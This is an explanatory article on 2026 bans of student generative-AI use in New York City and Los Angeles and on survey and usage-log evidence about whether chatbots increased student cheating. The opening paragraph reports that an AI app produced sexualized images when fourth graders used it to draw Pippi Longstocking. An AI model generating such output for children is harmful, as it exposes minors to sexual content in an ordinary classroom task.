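Parents led the campaigns for new bans. According to The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026), parents in Los Angeles were angry about how much time young children spent on school devices, and some reported that an AI app had produced sexualized images when fourth graders used it to draw Pippi Longstocking.

In March 2026, New York's education department released draft guidelines that left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. More than 6,000 people commented, many of them critically. In April, campaigners delivered a petition with more than 2,200 signatures calling for a two-year moratorium, Cayla Bamberger reported in the Daily News. On June 9, 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for a pause, according to News Times' *Majority of New York City Council members urge Mayor Mamdani to pause* (2026).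 The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark".

On September 2, 2026, both cities announced restrictions on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. The table gives the rules for the 2026–27 school year.

| District and grades | Student use of generative AI |
|---|---|
| New York City, 2-K (for two-year-olds) to grade 8 | Not permitted; nearly 600,000 students |
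| New York City, grades 9 to 12 | Two 45-minute lessons about AI for everyone; supervised use in career courses and in five pilots, which at most 50,000 students may join |
| Los Angeles, all grades | Blocked on district devices; about 378,000 students |

New York bars companion chatbots in every grade but makes exceptions for students with disabilities and English learners, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Samuels explains in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade.

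Los Angeles had previously let students aged 13 and over use approved tools after a course in digital citizenship. The district told K-12 Dive that the new rule covers this school year while it reviews the safeguards. Education Week (2026) reported that senior administrators imposed the rule on their own authority, citing the spirit of a June school board vote to limit screen time. Board members learned of it at a committee meeting. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, broadly agreed with the decision but did not expect the pause to last forever.

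No state had gone as far by the summer. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 11 new state laws on AI in teaching as of June 10, and the ones it describes require policies, guidance or courses instead of banning chatbots. Oklahoma, for example, required every district to adopt a written AI policy and let parents opt their children out of AI tools. A New York bill to prohibit most classroom AI below ninth grade was still a proposal. Alabama barred all digital tools from kindergarten and state-funded preschool programs, according to Education Week's *Welcome to the 'Funky' Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate* (2026), but Tennessee lawmakers weakened a similar bill for elementary schools.

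Other districts may follow the two largest. *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in September that about half the candidates in Chicago's November school board election had signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium. Smaller districts in at least five states had already blocked or limited chatbots.

### The case for and against the new bans

The 2023 bans were mainly a response to cheating. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defended the 2026 moratorium on broader grounds, saying that children need to build relationships with teachers and "wrestle with tough problems on their own". Supporters of the moratorium also want companies to prove that their products are safe and useful before schools adopt them, which is reasonable given how little the Tennessee trial found after two years.

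Enforcement has become harder since 2023 because companies now build generative AI into search engines, design software and translation tools. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google searches, though students can hardly avoid reading them. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, said in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that turning the technology off for whole schools might be impossible. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, called this "a lazy argument" against trying and said restrictions could push companies to remove the worst features. Districts can still block the chatbots that write essays and solve problems on request, which are the tools that worry most parents.

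Some educators fear that bans will also block useful software. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English. New York's exceptions largely address her concern. Jaime Casap, a former Google executive, defends an AI reading test in New Mexico in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* The test flagged 16.7 percent of first graders for signs of dyslexia, close to national estimates, while the previous test flagged 45 percent. Casap acknowledges that neither city's policy is aimed at such tests, but he fears that a general hostility to AI will spread to them. Some New Mexico districts have already paused the test over concerns about recordings of children's voices.

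A harder problem is that New York may learn little from its year of study. Younger students will not use the software, so the moratorium can't show whether it would have helped them. The high school pilots allow only limited use. Edia, a math program that coaches students step by step, is limited to 20 minutes a week, while the Tennessee students had daily sessions and still gained little. The pilots may reveal practical problems, but any effect on test scores will probably be too small to detect. An advisory group is due to report in April 2027, and the Los Angeles committee will make its recommendations by the end of the school year.

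Singer has taken neither side. She told PBS that parents were right to be concerned after earlier technologies had fallen short, and she told Fresh Air that parents did not trust the industry to protect their children. But in the PBS interview she called the divide between students' use of AI in and out of school "a false split". Teenagers already ask chatbots about the calories in a salad or the capital of Mongolia. She thinks that what schools should teach about AI depends on whether people want them to train workers, educate citizens or help children find out who they are, and most parents she talks to want all three.

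## Did ChatGPT increase cheating? What the surveys measured

School districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 largely because they expected students to cheat with it, but nobody had yet measured whether students did. Singer reported some of the first substantial figures in December 2023, in a New York Times article that drew on two sets of surveys. Stanford researchers had asked high school students about cheating, and the Pew Research Center had asked teenagers whether they used ChatGPT.

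The Stanford surveys covered more than 40 U.S. high schools in 2023. Between 60 and 70 percent of students said they had recently cheated, about the same share as in previous years. Denise Pope, a senior lecturer in education who helped run the surveys, told Singer that "we're just not seeing the change in the data." Pew found that 13 percent of teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that nearly a third had heard nothing about it.

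The technology site Slashdot reproduced the article's headline as *Cheating Fears Over Chatbots Were Overblown, New Research Suggests*. Singer was more cautious in the text, writing that the alarm may have been overblown "at least in high schools" and that the trends could change as more students became familiar with AI tools.

Neither survey covered college students, and recorded cases of AI cheating were rising at British universities. EdScoop's *AI cheating is on the rise* (2025), which summarizes an investigation by The Guardian, reports 1.6 cases per 1,000 students in 2022–23 and 5.1 the following year. These figures include only students who were caught, so some of the increase may come from universities looking harder.

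### Why Pew's figure appeared as both 13 and 19 percent

Pew surveyed 1,453 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between September 26 and October 23, 2023. About two-thirds had heard of ChatGPT, and 19 percent of that group had used it for schoolwork. That is about 13 percent of all teenagers, as Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. teens who've heard of ChatGPT* explains. Some news reports, including ABC30's *Controversial AI ChatGPT didn't increase cheating in high schools, Stanford study finds*, gave 19 percent as the share of all teenagers, but Singer used the correct number.

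The 13 percent figure is an average across a wide range of ages. Among students who knew of ChatGPT, about a quarter of 11th and 12th graders had used it for schoolwork, compared with 12 percent of seventh and eighth graders.

It also measures use, which includes asking for an explanation of photosynthesis as well as handing in a chatbot's essay. Of the teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT, 57 percent said it was unacceptable to use it to write essays and 20 percent said it was acceptable, but they split almost evenly on using it for math problems.

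### How the Stanford researchers measured cheating

The cheating figures came from Challenge Success, a school reform nonprofit co-founded by Pope and affiliated with Stanford's Graduate School of Education. It has surveyed students for more than 15 years about sleep, homework, family pressure and cheating. Pope and her colleague Victor Lee described the method in an interview, *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023). The anonymous surveys list specific acts, such as copying material word for word or knowingly looking at someone else's answer during a test, instead of asking "Do you cheat?" The overall cheating rate is the share of students who report at least one of these acts in the past month.

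For *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), Lee, Pope and two colleagues compared surveys from the same three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release, since comparing different schools could mislead. Cheating stayed "relatively stable" overall, although the changes varied by type, such as cheating with other students or with AI. Most students thought schools should not allow a chatbot to write an entire paper, but they supported using one to get started or to explain a new concept.

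Lee, Pope and Sarah Miles, Challenge Success's research director, gave some of the underlying survey figures in the education magazine Kappan. In 2019, between 21 and 30.1 percent of students, depending on the type of school, said they had paraphrased or copied a few sentences without credit in the past month. In 2023 the range was 24.8 to 31.2 percent, a difference the three authors regard as noise. This question is a poor guide to AI use, because a student who hands in paragraphs written by a chatbot may not think of them as copied from a source.

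Survey questions about AI use are more useful here. Gallagher reports in *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* that about 9 to 16 percent of students at four high schools surveyed in the fall of 2023 had used a chatbot to write essays. In the Challenge Success surveys for the 2023–24 and 2024–25 school years, about one student in ten had AI complete a whole paper, according to the Kappan article. These figures don't come from a fixed group of schools, but they give no sign that the most blatant form of AI cheating was spreading quickly.

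The Kappan article adds that one paper in ten is a lot for a teacher with up to 150 students. But the survey counted students, and a student who had a chatbot write one paper may have written all the others, so the share of papers that chatbots wrote could be well below one in ten.

In a larger follow-up study, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,354 students at six schools and again concluded that AI had not altered the pattern of cheating. The study came out in February 2026, but the students answered around the spring of 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Use of chatbots for schoolwork grew a great deal after that.

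### How cheating can change while the rate stays the same

Suppose 65 of 100 students cheat in a given month, all of them by copying from friends. The next year, 30 of the 65 switch to a chatbot. The overall rate is still 65 percent, although almost half of the students who cheat now use AI.

The rate also stays at 65 if the same students cheat more often or copy more each time. A student who copies one homework answer in a month counts once, and so does a student who has a chatbot do the homework every night. A student who used to borrow two sentences from a website and now hands in a complete essay from ChatGPT still counts once.

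So the Stanford result is good evidence against the fear that chatbots would turn large numbers of honest students into cheats, but it can't show how much schoolwork students were handing over to chatbots. Lee, Pope and Miles describe AI as a change in how students have long cheated, and they note that students could buy finished papers well before 2022. That comparison is fair for students who already bought essays, but it is less reassuring about those who used to copy a few sentences, since they had to write the rest themselves.

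Daniel Buck made a similar criticism in *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone's Doing It*, published in Education Next. He argued that even if the rate of cheating was steady, the range of assignments on which students cheated had "almost certainly increased". He also thought the Stanford researchers had looked too early. A high school senior in Wisconsin told him that classmates took a year to realize how much ChatGPT could do for them, and that its use took off only in 2023–24. The follow-up by Chen and colleagues partly answers his objection about timing, because it reached students near the end of that school year. It doesn't answer his claim about the range of assignments, but his evidence for that was mainly conversations with a few students and teachers.

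### How far to trust students' answers

People may not admit to cheating, even anonymously. Pope told Spector that students are "surprisingly honest" when they know a survey is meant to improve their school, and that students in follow-up discussion groups said the numbers seemed accurate. If anything, she said, students underreport how often they cheat.

Underreporting would not distort the trend if it stayed constant. If a tenth of cheating students lied in both 2019 and 2023, both rates would be too low but the trend would be right. The trend would be wrong only if students had become less likely to report cheating, perhaps because using a chatbot seems worse than copying a friend's worksheet, or because they no longer think of it as something to report. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, suspect that such problems may help explain the flat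 surveys. They cite other surveys, designed to make embarrassing answers easier to give, in which 20 to 34 percent of college students said they had used AI to cheat.

The schools were also not a random sample of the country, because Challenge Success surveys schools as part of its work to improve them. At the four schools in Gallagher's article, the share of students who had used a chatbot to write essays was close to the share of teenagers nationally who had used ChatGPT for any schoolwork, which suggests that these schools may be unusual. Some of the similarity arises because Pew's sample was younger and its question named only ChatGPT. If students at these schools did take up chatbots early, the steady cheating rate there is more impressive, because there was more AI use that could have raised it. But the finding may not hold for schools with larger classes or less attention to student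 stress.

People also disagree about what counts as cheating. In 2024–25, 49 percent of students in the Challenge Success survey had used AI to generate ideas for schoolwork, and 40 percent had used it to revise or improve an assignment. A researcher who counted either as cheating would get a much higher rate than one who counted only papers written entirely by AI. One student in the Kappan article described checking finished math problems with AI and, when really lost, studying its solution. Some teachers would encourage that, and others would forbid it on graded homework.

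Lee, Pope and Miles heard of students who were wrongly accused of using AI and then began using it to alter their writing so that teachers would not accuse them again.

*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of computing students, found that only 25 percent of high school students said they had never used generative AI inappropriately, compared with 66 percent of college students and 51 percent of university students. More than a third of the high school students thought it was ethical to generate an entire assignment and submit it, provided they understood it first. These students chose a subject in which AI is especially capable, and they decided for themselves what counted as inappropriate, so their answers aren't directly comparable with the one in ten figure for handing in a whole AI-written paper. But they suggest that a question about whole papers misses a lot of behavior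 that students themselves consider wrong.

### Use, admitted cheating and perceived cheating

Pew has repeated its survey each fall and found large increases in use. The share of teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled to 26 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*. For the most recent survey, *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025 and found that 54 percent had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. The question now covered all chatbots, so some of the increase since 2024 may come from the wording. Other estimates are higher, including the one in the title of DeJager's *84% of students use AI for homework* (2026).

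Heavy use is much less common. In Pew's 2025 survey, 10 percent of teenagers said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21 percent did some of it that way and 23 percent a little. The most common tasks were researching a topic (48 percent) and solving math problems (43 percent). The 10 percent could include both students who submit a chatbot's answers every night and students who ask it to check every assignment, because Pew's question doesn't distinguish between them.

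Pew also asked teenagers how often they thought students at their schools used chatbots to cheat. Thirty-four percent said extremely or very often and 25 percent said somewhat often, a total of 59 percent. Fourteen percent said rarely or never, and 15 percent were not sure.

These surveys measured three different things:

| What students reported | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use: ChatGPT for schoolwork | Fall 2023 | 13% | Pew Research Center |
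| Use: ChatGPT for schoolwork | Fall 2024 | 26% | Pew Research Center |
| Use: any chatbot for schoolwork | Fall 2025 | 54% | McClain and colleagues |
| Admitted cheating: any kind, past month | 2023 | 60–70% | Spector |
| Admitted cheating: a whole paper by AI | 2023–24 and 2024–25 | About 10% | Kappan |
| Perceived cheating: AI cheating happens at least somewhat often at their school | Fall 2025 | 59% | McClain and colleagues |

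The 59 percent figure is the share of teenagers who said that cheating with AI happened often at their school, not the share who cheated. If 50 students in a school of 1,000 regularly handed in chatbot essays and everyone knew about it, nearly all 1,000 could truthfully say that it happened often. Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76 percent said so. They may know more about what their friends do, or they may assume that others behave as they do. Michael Robb, head of research at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Education Week that teachers and students both find it hard to say where appropriate use ends and cheating begins.

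Many teachers have the same impression as the teenagers. Casey Cuny, a California high school English teacher with 23 years of experience, said in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025) that cheating was "off the charts" and the worst of his career. The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) reports that teachers across the country are rethinking homework or giving it up because students use chatbots to do it. Unlike survey researchers, teachers see the work itself, but they can't always tell who wrote it. Their decisions about homework are better evidence that they have lost confidence in it than of how many students cheat.

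### Evidence from the time students spend on problems

Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, an online math program, instead of surveying students. The records cover 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

The researchers compared how long students spent on word problems and graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, but a graph problem is harder to hand over because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. Chatbot use should therefore have reduced times mainly for word problems, while students becoming quicker or less patient should have reduced times for both.

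The second pattern appeared after ChatGPT's release and kept growing. By the fall of 2025, high school students' time on word problems had dropped by about 31 percent relative to graph problems. The drop was 27 percent for college students and 9 percent for middle school students, with no detectable change in fifth grade, where children have less freedom to use chatbots on their own.

The researchers then looked at a college math placement test that some students take under supervision and others take alone. Time spent on word problems fell only among the unsupervised students. In the supervised tests, the odds of correctly answering word problems that checked whether students had retained earlier material fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. That would lower a 60 percent chance of a correct answer to about 53 percent. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to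 44 percent.

This is the best evidence of a change that the cheating surveys did not detect. Copying a friend's answer is also quick, so average times should not have fallen so far if students had only switched from friends to chatbots. More students were probably taking shortcuts, or the same students were taking them on more problems. The loss of knowledge also fits the Turkish experiment, in which students with an ordinary chatbot practiced well and then did worse on the exam.

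The study still does not measure cheating. Some teachers may have allowed chatbots, and average times can't show how many students used one. The supervised comparison and the test of retained knowledge come from college placement, so the only evidence for high schools is the change in time. The results are also about math, while most of the alarm in 2023 was about essays.

### Singer's "industrial scale" remark

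In August 2026 Singer told PBS that some chatbots "have fueled industrial scale student cheating". She was listing parents' worries, but she stated this one as a fact. Her statement sounds like a reversal of her 2023 article.

Both can be right, because they describe different quantities in different years. The article was about the share of students who cheated at all, in a year when 13 percent of teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. "Industrial scale" describes the amount of cheating, which can grow enormously while the share of students who cheat stays at 60 to 70 percent. Use for schoolwork had also roughly quadrupled by the fall of 2025, though Pew's later question was broader.

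Singer's 2023 statement is better supported than her later one. The 2023 article relied on surveys that asked about cheating directly, and the follow-up found the same pattern at six schools in 2024. Singer gave PBS no figures for the later remark. The ALEKS records and teachers' accounts make a large increase in AI-assisted shortcuts likely, but nobody has counted how many assignments American students give to chatbots against their teachers' rules. But the 2023 headline was too broad, because a steady cheating rate in the first year, when most teenagers had not tried ChatGPT for schoolwork, could not show that fears about later years were overblown.
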